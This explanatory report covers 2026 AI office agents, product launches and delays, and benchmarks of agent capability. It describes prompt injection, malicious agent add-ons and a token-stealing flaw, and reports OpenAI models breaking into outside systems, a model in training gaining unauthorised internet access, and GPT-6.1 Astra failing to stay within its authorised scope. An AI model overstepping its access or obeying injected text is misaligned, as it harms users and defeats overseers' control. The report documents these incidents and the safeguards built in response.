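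Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that it had written "pretty much" all of Cowork's code. The team took about a week and a half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks* adds that the team had already built prototypes and that Claude Code provided much of the foundation. The short schedule therefore probably covers mainly the new interface rather than an entire agent product.

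The sandbox doesn't protect the files in the folder the user shares. Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction, and it later added deletion protection after a user accidentally lost some, according to Nolan. Prompt injection also remained a risk. Anthropic's help page told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an attack, which Willison thought was unfair to ask of people who don't program.

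### From Codex to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI moved towards office work in several steps. On 2 February 2026 it released a Codex desktop app for Macs. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) describes the app as more intuitive than earlier versions, but it was still for programmers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* calls it a "command center for agents" and argues that the main difficulty had become supervising many agents at once. Each agent works in its own thread, and the app groups threads by project. Willison's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) notes that the app also added scheduled tasks and support for skills, which are reusable sets of instructions.

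In April OpenAI used Codex to power workspace agents, which a team can build once and share in ChatGPT or Slack. They replaced custom GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. OpenAI runs them in the cloud, so they can keep working when nobody on the team is at a computer. Administrators can limit which tools each group may use and can suspend an agent, according to Claw Times' *OpenAI Launches Workspace Agents in ChatGPT, Replacing Custom GPTs with Team-Level Automation* (2026).

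ChatGPT Work then brought Codex's technology to individual office workers on 9 July. By then, OpenAI counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users, over 1 million of whom used it for work outside software development. This suggests that OpenAI, like Anthropic, was responding to what its users already did, though OpenAI doesn't explain how it classified their work.

A user might ask ChatGPT Work to explain why a month's spending differed from the budget. The agent can gather figures from connected apps, make a spreadsheet and slides, and ask for approval before important actions. The desktop version can also use local files and operate other programs by clicking and typing. In a second check called Auto-review, a model reviews certain actions in connected apps before they happen, to prevent the agent from sharing sensitive information.

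OpenAI says its finance team cut monthly closing and forecasting from days to hours. It doesn't compare those times with similar months or say how long people spent checking the results.

### OpenClaw and agents that stay on

At first, Cowork worked only when its user opened an app and assigned a task. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread rapidly in early 2026, could run all the time. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it with the help of OpenAI's coding models. It ran on the user's own computer or a rented server, took requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and checked at regular intervals whether anything needed doing. Users could also give it access to their email, calendar, files and other accounts.

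This made OpenClaw convenient, but it also gave attackers more ways in and more to steal. Security researchers found a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, that let attackers use a malicious link to steal the key controlling a user's agent and then run commands on the user's machine. The developers fixed the flaw. Attackers also uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public collection of add-ons. Some of these skills were designed to get users to install software that steals passwords.

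Fixing individual flaws doesn't remove the underlying risk. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A personal agent that handles email does all three, so a prompt injection in a single message could make it send private data to an attacker.

OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. A dot works on a computer in OpenAI's cloud and can help before the user asks, for example by noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer tested one. The dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and helped him complete an insurance form by finding his lease and checking city websites and budget documents. Newton found it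 highly capable, though his testing was limited.

By December, a dot could fill in saved passwords and pay for purchases if the user approved. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says a dot never sees the actual card details. The user still has to notice if the dot is about to buy the wrong thing.

Dots still depend on the earlier agents for some work. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a dot can start a ChatGPT Work or Codex thread to do a job, and that the thread counts towards the subscriber's usage limits.

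### How agents worked longer without supervision

When Ars Technica tested the agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser in 2025, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Work can keep working on a project for hours, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Newer models were part of the reason, but harnesses had also gained several ways to keep a long task on track.

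One is context compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a summary, as Codex does. In Willison's task, the summary might list the drafts Claude had already checked and leave out the text of the search results. If the summary also left out something important, the agent would have to find it again or carry on without it.

Memory files carry information from one task to the next. Cowork users can write standing instructions for all their work or for one folder, such as the format they prefer for reports. Claude also remembers things on its own. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), this memory has worked across chat and Cowork since August 2026, and users can edit or delete each item. With dots, by contrast, Engadget found that users couldn't delete a single memory and had to delete the entire dot to clear what it had retained. Being able to delete individual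 memories matters because one wrong memory can affect many later tasks.

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs, that an agent opens only when a task calls for it. A company's skill for monthly reports might contain a template and rules for rounding figures, which would take up no room in the context window during other work. But a skill can make results worse. *The Regression Tax* (2026), a paper on why this happens, compares the same agents with and without skills on questions about financial documents and on spreadsheet edits, both of which it counts as tasks an office worker would recognise.

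Sub-agents let a main agent hand over part of a job. Each sub-agent has its own context window and returns only its result, so the main agent doesn't have to read everything the others read. Anthropic says in *Claude Cowork* that the product splits big projects into parts that run at the same time. One agent can also check another's work. The Center for AI Safety added a critic to its freelance tests because agents were too optimistic about their own output, and the critic improved the results.

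Agents also need a way to use other companies' software. In November 2024, Anthropic introduced an open standard for this, the Model Context Protocol. A small program called a server lists what an app can do, such as search messages or add a calendar entry, and any compatible harness can offer those actions to its model as tools. Connecting 5 agents to 20 apps could otherwise take 100 separate connections, but with the standard it takes 25 pieces of software, one for each agent and each app. Each new connection can also expose the agent to more text from strangers.

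With scheduling, a person doesn't have to start each task. For example, ChatGPT Work can check a set of websites every morning and send a report. Errors in a scheduled task may go unnoticed for longer because the user isn't there when the task runs.

### Products by December 2026

The boundary between chat assistants and agents had become less visible by late 2026. On 16 September, Anthropic (2026) began making Cowork's abilities available in every conversation, so users no longer had to choose a mode before assigning a task. It had already brought Cowork to phones and the web in July (Hale, 2026, *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web*). The desktop app remained the fullest version because it alone let Claude use local files and the user's browser (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*).

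In November, Anthropic added its own office software. TechRadar's *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes* describes Claude Meetings, which lets Claude join a video call and start on the work while people are still talking. Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet that people and Claude edit together. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Claude takes on MS Office, Google Workplace tools with latest update*, Claude Data turns plain-English questions into queries on a company's databases, including those in Snowflake or Salesforce.

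Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available on 16 June. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone*, credits the upgraded version to Microsoft and Anthropic together. In September, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Spaces, an environment where people and agents work together (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*).

Google's path is harder to trace back to its coding agents. Its consumer product Gemini Agent took over features from Project Mariner, a browser agent. For companies, Google unveiled the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on the same day in April that OpenAI launched workspace agents.

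The table gives the latest confirmed status of each company's main products.

| Company | Product | Latest confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude with Cowork built in | Gradual release to Pro and Max subscribers from September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Meetings, Sheets and Whiteboards | Beta, November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Data | Generally available, November 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work | Released from July 2026; on the desktop, open to every plan |
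| OpenAI | Dots | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise, December 2026 |
| Google | Gemini Spark, a personal agent | US beta planned for late May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Copilot Cowork | Generally available, June 2026 |
| Meta | Muse, a personal agent | Free to use, September 2026 |

Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a share of the transactions Muse carries out. OpenAI charges for dots through subscriptions, although companies on the Enterprise plan can try them free until 13 January 2027.

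### Single pieces of work and whole jobs

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task comes with a request and reference files, takes a person about seven hours, and produces a file such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck.

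For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was more accurate. The judgements were partly subjective, as two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

Good work still has to be checked, and checking removes most of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time a person needs if they let a model try once, review the result and redo the task when it isn't good enough:

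*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the review time, *w* is the share of tasks on which the model beats the professional, and *H* is the time a person needs to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and beat the professional on 39% of tasks, so *T* is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The user saves 44 minutes, although the model works 90 times as fast as a person.

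| Model | Share won | Speed before review | Speed with review and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

With GPT-4o, the user would have lost time. The formula underestimates the time saved in one respect, because it assumes a person starts again whenever the model's work is judged worse than a professional's. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing work as usable but weaker than the professional's. But about 3% of it would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance because it gave a wrong diagnosis, and the formula leaves out the harm from such mistakes.

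Part of the remaining gap came from poor checking. GPT-5 originally checked how its work looked in only 15% of cases. OpenAI then instructed it to turn each page into an image and inspect the image, which raised this to 97% and improved its win rate by five percentage points. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. This visual check serves the same purpose as tests in coding, but it doesn't verify the figures on a slide.

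GDPval also gives the model all the context it needs. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. A manager's real requests often resemble the shorter version.

Projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to a whole job. Its grading standard resembles GDPval's, so its much lower scores probably reflect harder projects. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among its evaluators, far above GDPval's 71%, but agreement is easier when almost every project fails.

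Several benchmarks from 2026 test parts of office work that GDPval leaves out. *ShellBench* (2026) compares their designs. AutomationBench has 600 business workflows across 47 simulated apps, with company rules that the agent must follow and misleading records. A program checks whether the agent left the apps in the right state. APEX-Agents uses 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks and measures whether an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task. Someone who schedules a weekly report needs that kind of consistency. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass all eight only 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

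Agents also make ordinary professional mistakes in these tests. *MBABench* (2026) has agents build complete financial spreadsheets and finds that even the best often fail to meet simple but important standards. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) describes agents that omit critical information or contradict themselves when a task depends on dozens of related files.

Some of these benchmarks use AI judges, whose scores need to be interpreted carefully. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index ranked models in nearly the same order as people did, but greatly overestimated the newest ones. Judging a report against a checklist may be easier than judging a 3D model, so the error could be smaller for office documents.

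Companies seem to use the agents in line with these results. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, finance, legal and marketing departments kept their core work for themselves and mostly gave Claude supporting tasks, such as project updates, slide decks and background research.

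## When did a capable model not lead to a launch?

Several times between 2024 and 2026, a developer had a working model but withheld the product, some of its functions or access for some users. Most of these delays lasted days or months. The main exception was GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned public release OpenAI shelved after internal tests. Developers usually cited safety, which explains fairly well what they withheld, but computing capacity, regulation and planned product events also affected when people got access.

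The table lists the OpenAI cases.

| Case | What OpenAI withheld | For how long | Reason given | What users had instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, Jan 2025 | Access for anyone but US subscribers on the $200 plan | Almost six months for Plus subscribers | To monitor real use and improve safeguards | Deep research, on Plus from Feb 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Access for Plus and Team users | Up to a week | Heavy demand, according to the press | Deep research |
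| ChatGPT agent in Europe, July 2025 | Access for users in most of Europe | At least a week | None | Deep research |
| August 2026 pause | Training of models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | To secure its research systems | Existing products |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | Advanced cyber functions | No end date given | Possible "Critical" cyber ability | The rest of the model |
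| September 2026 pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's unauthorised internet access | Existing products and several new ones |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, Sept 2026 | The whole model | Still not released by 30 Oct 2026 | It didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |

### Operator and prompt injection

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to launch Operator in January. On 7 January, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) relays both reports but gives no earlier target date, so the length of the delay is unknown. Operator launched on 23 January, still in the month Bloomberg had reported. Bloomberg's sources had also expected a developer version at launch, but it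 came almost seven weeks later.

Anthropic had released computer use to developers in October 2024 with the same problem unsolved. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for releasing it without proper safeguards, and said OpenAI would have faced "tons of hate" for the same decision. His remark suggests that OpenAI was concerned about its reputation as well as the risk.

OpenAI's safety policy at the time, the Preparedness Framework, allowed it to release any model with a risk rating of "medium" or lower. OpenAI rated Operator "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories, so the policy did not require a small launch.

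OpenAI gave a more practical reason for first releasing Operator to a small group of users it could monitor closely. It had hired testers in 20 countries to try to defeat the agent's safeguards, but had told them to avoid causing real harm because the agent was connected to the internet. Some built mock websites and email accounts for their attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests might miss the worst real-world risks. It planned to add other subscribers once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale".

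Plus subscribers got Operator's abilities 175 days later, as part of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI offered the new agent to far more people even though it considered the agent riskier overall and still hadn't solved prompt injection. In December, Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI had said some of these attacks were likely to persist. OpenAI had evidently reduced the risk to a level it would accept instead of waiting for a solution.

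Safety also doesn't fully explain why OpenAI limited Operator to its most expensive plan. Ten days after Operator, it launched deep research on the same $200 plan, although deep research only read pages. Limiting a new agent to that plan also reduced the computing power OpenAI needed. But deep research reached Plus subscribers after 23 days, and they waited much longer for Operator's abilities, which is consistent with greater concern about an agent that acts on websites.

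### ChatGPT agent's late arrivals

When ChatGPT agent launched on 17 July 2025, OpenAI promised it to Pro subscribers by the end of the day and to Plus and Team users over the next few days. BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide* reports that heavy demand from Pro users then delayed access for Plus and Team users. OpenAI said on 24 July that everyone eligible had access. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Finally Rolling Out ChatGPT Agent for Eligible Users After Week-Long Delay* (2025) overstates the delay, because Plus and Team users had never been due to get the agent on the first day.

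Users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had to wait longer and still didn't have access on 24 July. OpenAI said only that it was still working on access for them. The Bridge Chronicle attributes the wait to compliance and infrastructure but doesn't name a source. OpenAI's release notes for the agent don't give a date for their access.

Data protection rules are a plausible reason some features did not launch in Europe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that the company repeatedly excluded Europe when it launched features that read personal data. In June 2025, it let deep research search the email and files of Plus and Pro subscribers, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It applied the same exclusion to its health feature in January 2026.

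A month before the deep research change, OpenAI gave European subscribers a version of ChatGPT's memory that draws on past conversations. They had to switch it on themselves, while subscribers elsewhere who already used memory got it automatically, a difference that computing cost wouldn't explain.

With Dots, its always-on agents of September 2026, OpenAI excluded the three European markets only for Pro, a plan for individuals, and not for its business plan. A lack of suitable computers in Europe would probably have affected both plans, which suggests that the exclusion had another cause.

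No single law explains all of these exclusions. ChatGPT agent was unavailable in Switzerland, which is outside the EU, but OpenAI didn't list the UK as excluded. Dots were unavailable to Pro users in both Switzerland and the UK. Some waits were also very short. European subscribers got deep research's GitHub connection just a week after OpenAI began offering it elsewhere. Regulation probably contributed to the delays, but OpenAI hasn't said which rules mattered.

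### The August 2026 pause

In 2026 OpenAI began holding back training as well as products. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Separately, early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber ability in the Preparedness Framework.

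Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, limited their network access and monitored more of what its models did with tools. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If an alert concerned a likely violation of the most important security limits, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

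Some work stopped for more than two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs, and later said it had restarted the large run on 28 August. It also delayed many training and testing jobs for Astra until it had moved them to more secure systems. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

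OpenAI kept adding to its products in the meantime. On 25 August, a week after the announcement, it let ChatGPT Work complete tasks on websites where the user had signed in. A training pause mainly delays models that would have come out later, so its effect on launch dates is hard to measure.

### GPT-6 Astra and restricted first access

The possible "Critical" rating had a clearer effect on what OpenAI released than on when OpenAI released it. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and launched it as GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. At first, only a limited set of organisations had access. By 9 September, according to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT's voice feature could also use the model, depending on the user's plan.

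The limits on cyber functions lasted longer. Axios reported on 1 September that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers Astra's full cyber abilities. The public version refused advanced cyber requests. In late September, OpenAI released Codex Security Cloud, which scans a customer's code for security flaws and prepares fixes for people to review. It uses models called Daybreak Blue, which customers can use only through that service. This lets a company get help defending its own software without giving it a general tool that it could use to attack someone else's.

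Anthropic also gave only limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Google restricted first access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Starting with a small group reduces both the opportunity for misuse and the demand for computing power, so a restricted release alone doesn't show the developer's motive.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

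This problem is harder to contain than an advanced cyber ability. OpenAI could train GPT-6 Astra to refuse cyber requests and still sell the model for other uses. But an agent may exceed its authority during any task, even a routine one like tidying a mailbox, so removing one function wouldn't make it safe. A more capable agent could make the problem worse, since it can do more before anyone notices.

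The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it said was better than GPT-6 Sol at coding, computer use and professional work. The model was released in ChatGPT Work and Codex, starting with Pro users. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. Sol ranks below Astra in OpenAI's range. In ordinary chats from October, OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for its most demanding reasoning option and GPT-6 Sol for the other options on paid plans.

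OpenAI had presumably already planned to release GPT-6.1 Sol, since it could hardly have developed a replacement in a day. GPT-6 Astra remained available and powered the new dots, so customers still got new agents but missed an upgrade to the most capable model. By 30 October, OpenAI's release notes still didn't list GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Did the September pause end?

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October 2026 after an 11-day pause over security concerns, so the pause began on 20 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October.

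OpenAI's pause in training began after a model in training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have and reached an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI then had teams of agents search its training systems for weaknesses. The agents found more weaknesses, which OpenAI says it fixed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports two reasons for caution about those assurances. METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem was wider than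 the two incidents that led to the pauses.

When OpenAI announced the training restart on 23 October, it said it would train its most advanced models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. The restriction could slow the development of browser agents, which would have to be trained on copies or simulations of websites.

Product launches continued during the pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for Work and Codex on the third day of the pause, and GPT-6.1 Sol and dots a week later. OpenAI had already trained these models, so it could release them while it secured the systems for training the next ones.

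### Safety, cost and timing

Companies have an incentive to attribute a delay to safety, because caution sounds better than a shortage of processors. The claim is more convincing when caution hurts the company. The 2026 decisions are therefore better evidence of caution than Operator's small launch. OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, and it gave up a planned release of its most capable model. It probably lost much less by starting Operator with subscribers who paid $200 a month.

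OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because few companies would keep paying for an agent that broke into other firms' systems or ignored its limits.

Computing cost seems to have mainly affected who got access and how much they could use. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4.5, a chat model, was available only to Pro users "due to GPUs", the processors that run AI models. In September 2026, it introduced a $500 plan, the only Pro plan with a faster version of GPT-6 Astra.

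Safety monitoring also leaves less computing capacity for other work. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security.

The clearest sign of commercial timing is the 16 entries in OpenAI's release notes for 29 September 2026, the day of its developer conference. They include dots, GPT-6.1 Sol, the $500 plan and a tool for taking notes in meetings. These are unlikely to have all become ready on the same day, so OpenAI probably held some back for the event.

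## Which capability gains led to which launches?

Newly trained models led most clearly to Operator and ChatGPT agent, and probably to OpenAI's deep research. Claude computer use came from a broad improvement in Anthropic's general model. Devin and Manus were mainly new harnesses around existing models. Claude Code launched with a better model, but Anthropic's engineers had adopted the product three months earlier. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks a model can complete rose from a few minutes to about five hours. These estimates are too imprecise to tie any one launch to a sudden jump.

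### How to tell whether a model caused a launch

Developers release new models every few months, so almost any product comes out soon after one. The case that a new model led to a launch is stronger if the developer trained the model for the product's task, if the two appeared together, and if the product worked clearly worse with the previous model. The comparison with the previous model is the most informative evidence, because training for the task may add little, but companies seldom publish such comparisons.

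Operator is one of the strongest examples of a capability gain leading to a launch. OpenAI trained a model called Computer-Using Agent to operate a computer through its screen, and announced it on the same day as Operator. The comparison with an older model is indirect, but OpenAI's earlier models couldn't reliably identify where to click, so Operator could hardly have run on the standard GPT-4o.

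The comparison for ChatGPT agent is more direct. The agent's new model scored at least 12 points higher than OpenAI's o3 on a spreadsheet benchmark when both used the same spreadsheet program.

The launch of deep research depended less on a capability gain than it appears to. OpenAI trained a version of o3 for it, using the reinforcement learning methods behind o1, its first reasoning model. But Hugging Face's agent reached about four-fifths of deep research's GAIA score using o1 itself and a cruder browser. The special training probably made the product better and more dependable, but a passable version was possible without it.

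OpenAI trained codex-1 on coding tasks and released it with Codex. OpenAI says the model did well even without a custom harness. But the company already had a working coding agent, because Codex CLI had run on o3 and o4-mini a month earlier.

Claude computer use meets all three conditions about as well as Operator does, since Anthropic trained the model to locate points on a screen and earlier models couldn't do this reliably. Unlike Operator's, though, the new skill arrived as part of a general upgrade. Anthropic reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also rose from 33.4% to 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 36.0% to 46.0% on the airline part of TAU-bench, a test of tool use in customer service. Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced the same day, also beat the original Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

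Claude Code launched publicly alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that timing is the only clear evidence that the model led to the launch. Anthropic's engineers had already adopted the tool in November 2024, a month after the upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgrade's gain of almost 16 points on SWE-bench Verified therefore fits the start of real use better than the 13-point gain that came with the public launch. The relevant improvement may have come even earlier, because the prototype dates from about September. But employees could have had the upgraded model before its release, so the order of events doesn't show which version first made the tool useful.

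Devin's launch can't be traced to a new model. Cognition didn't name the model it used, and SWE-agent nearly matched Devin's score with an off-the-shelf version of GPT-4. Manus ran on Claude and on Qwen models that its developer, Butterfly Effect, had fine-tuned, but nobody outside the company knows how much the fine-tuning helped. Google's Deep Research is an intermediate case. Google trained a special version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for it, but launched it on the day it announced that model's successor, so a new general model can't have triggered the launch.

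In the table, "before" means the best earlier published result, with two exceptions. For Claude Code, it means the result from Anthropic's previous model, and for Manus and ChatGPT agent, it means the result from OpenAI's deep research. The sizes of the gains can't be compared across rows.

| Launch | Model | Score before and after | Conditions met | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, Mar 2024 | Not named | SWE-bench: 4.80% → 13.86% | None confirmed | New harness on existing models |
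| Claude computer use, Oct 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld, screenshots only: 7.8% → 14.9% | All three | Better general model, with some screen training |
| Deep Research in Gemini, Dec 2024 | Version of Gemini 1.5 Pro | — | Training, timing | New harness on an older model, with extra training |
| Operator, Jan 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | OSWorld: 22.0% → 38.1% | All three | Newly trained model |
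| Deep research in ChatGPT, Feb 2025 | Version of o3 | GAIA: 63.64% → 67.36% | Training, timing; comparison in part | Newly trained model, though an older one came close |
| Claude Code, Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified: 49.0% → 62.3% | Timing | Better general models, beginning before 3.7 |
| Manus, Mar 2025 | Claude and fine-tuned Qwen | GAIA Level 3: 47.6% → 57.7% (company's claim) | Some training | New harness on existing models |
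| Codex in the cloud, May 2025 | codex-1 | — | Training, timing | Newly trained model, improving an existing kind of agent |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | New model related to o3 | BrowseComp: 51.5% → 68.9% | Timing, comparison | New model and merged tools |
| Claude Cowork, Jan 2026 | Existing Claude models | — | None | Simpler interface, in response to demand |

### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Claude's coding gains were measured on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI no longer trusts. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had flawed tests, so a model would need luck or some memory of the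 original fix to score much above 84%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests lower every model's score and hide progress near the top of the scale, so they can't have produced Claude's rise from 33.4% to 62.3%. Memorised solutions raise scores, and could account for part of the rise if each new model had been trained on more of them than the last.

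### Why a small gain can make a product usable

Errors compound over a long task, as they did for the agents of 2023. If a task has 50 independent steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*⁵⁰. That is about 8% when *p* is 95% and about 61% when *p* is 99%.

The difference matters to users because each failure also takes up their time. The figures in the last column are based on an assumed ten minutes of the user's time to start an attempt and check the result.

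| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Steps completed half the time | User's time per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 14 | 130 minutes |
| 98% | 36% | 34 | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 69 | 17 minutes |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 | 13 minutes |

If the user could do the task alone in an hour, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would waste more than an hour on average, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time would save most of that hour. The difference on a benchmark of single steps would be only four points. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete in half of its attempts, so if the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the length of feasible tasks grows exponentially.

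The calculation breaks down once an agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share *r* of them, and repairs cost nothing, the chance of getting past each step without lasting damage becomes:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If an agent gets 95% of steps right (*p*) and recovers from 80% of its errors (*r*), its effective success rate is 99% per step. It can therefore finish as many tasks as an agent that makes an error on only one step in a hundred but never recovers. So training a model to reread an error message can matter as much as making it better at writing code.

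Even the corrected formula treats mistakes as random and independent, but real steps depend on one another. A failed test makes a repair more likely at the next step, while an overlooked instruction can spoil all the later steps without producing an error message.

Tasks also differ in ways that their length doesn't capture. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

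An agent with a 50% success rate may be quite predictable on a given kind of task. That helps explain why some customers found Devin worth paying for after they had learned which tasks to give it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) warns that this isn't how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

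METR has models attempt software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks of many lengths, and then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, the predicted chance of success is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%. The number β, which METR estimates for each model, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. These are some of the estimates that METR (2026) published in January:

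| Model and release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Related agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 | AutoGPT |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 | Claude Code |
| o3, Apr 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 | Codex CLI; versions of o3 in deep research and Codex |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 | Later versions of Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 | Claude Cowork, two months later |

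The estimates fit the broad history of the products. AutoGPT tried to run long projects on a model that could manage a few minutes of work, and Claude Code came out with a model that could manage about an hour. But agents did not become saleable at any single horizon. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of only about five minutes, and it was newer than the model SWE-agent used to match Devin. Cognition could still sell Devin because customers could choose short tasks and check the results.

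In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting method had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, and that this penalty had raised the strongest models' horizons. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256.

The correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In the January version, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but just over seven when METR excluded the public ones. Almost all of the drop came from removing a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that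 it hadn't trained on any of them.

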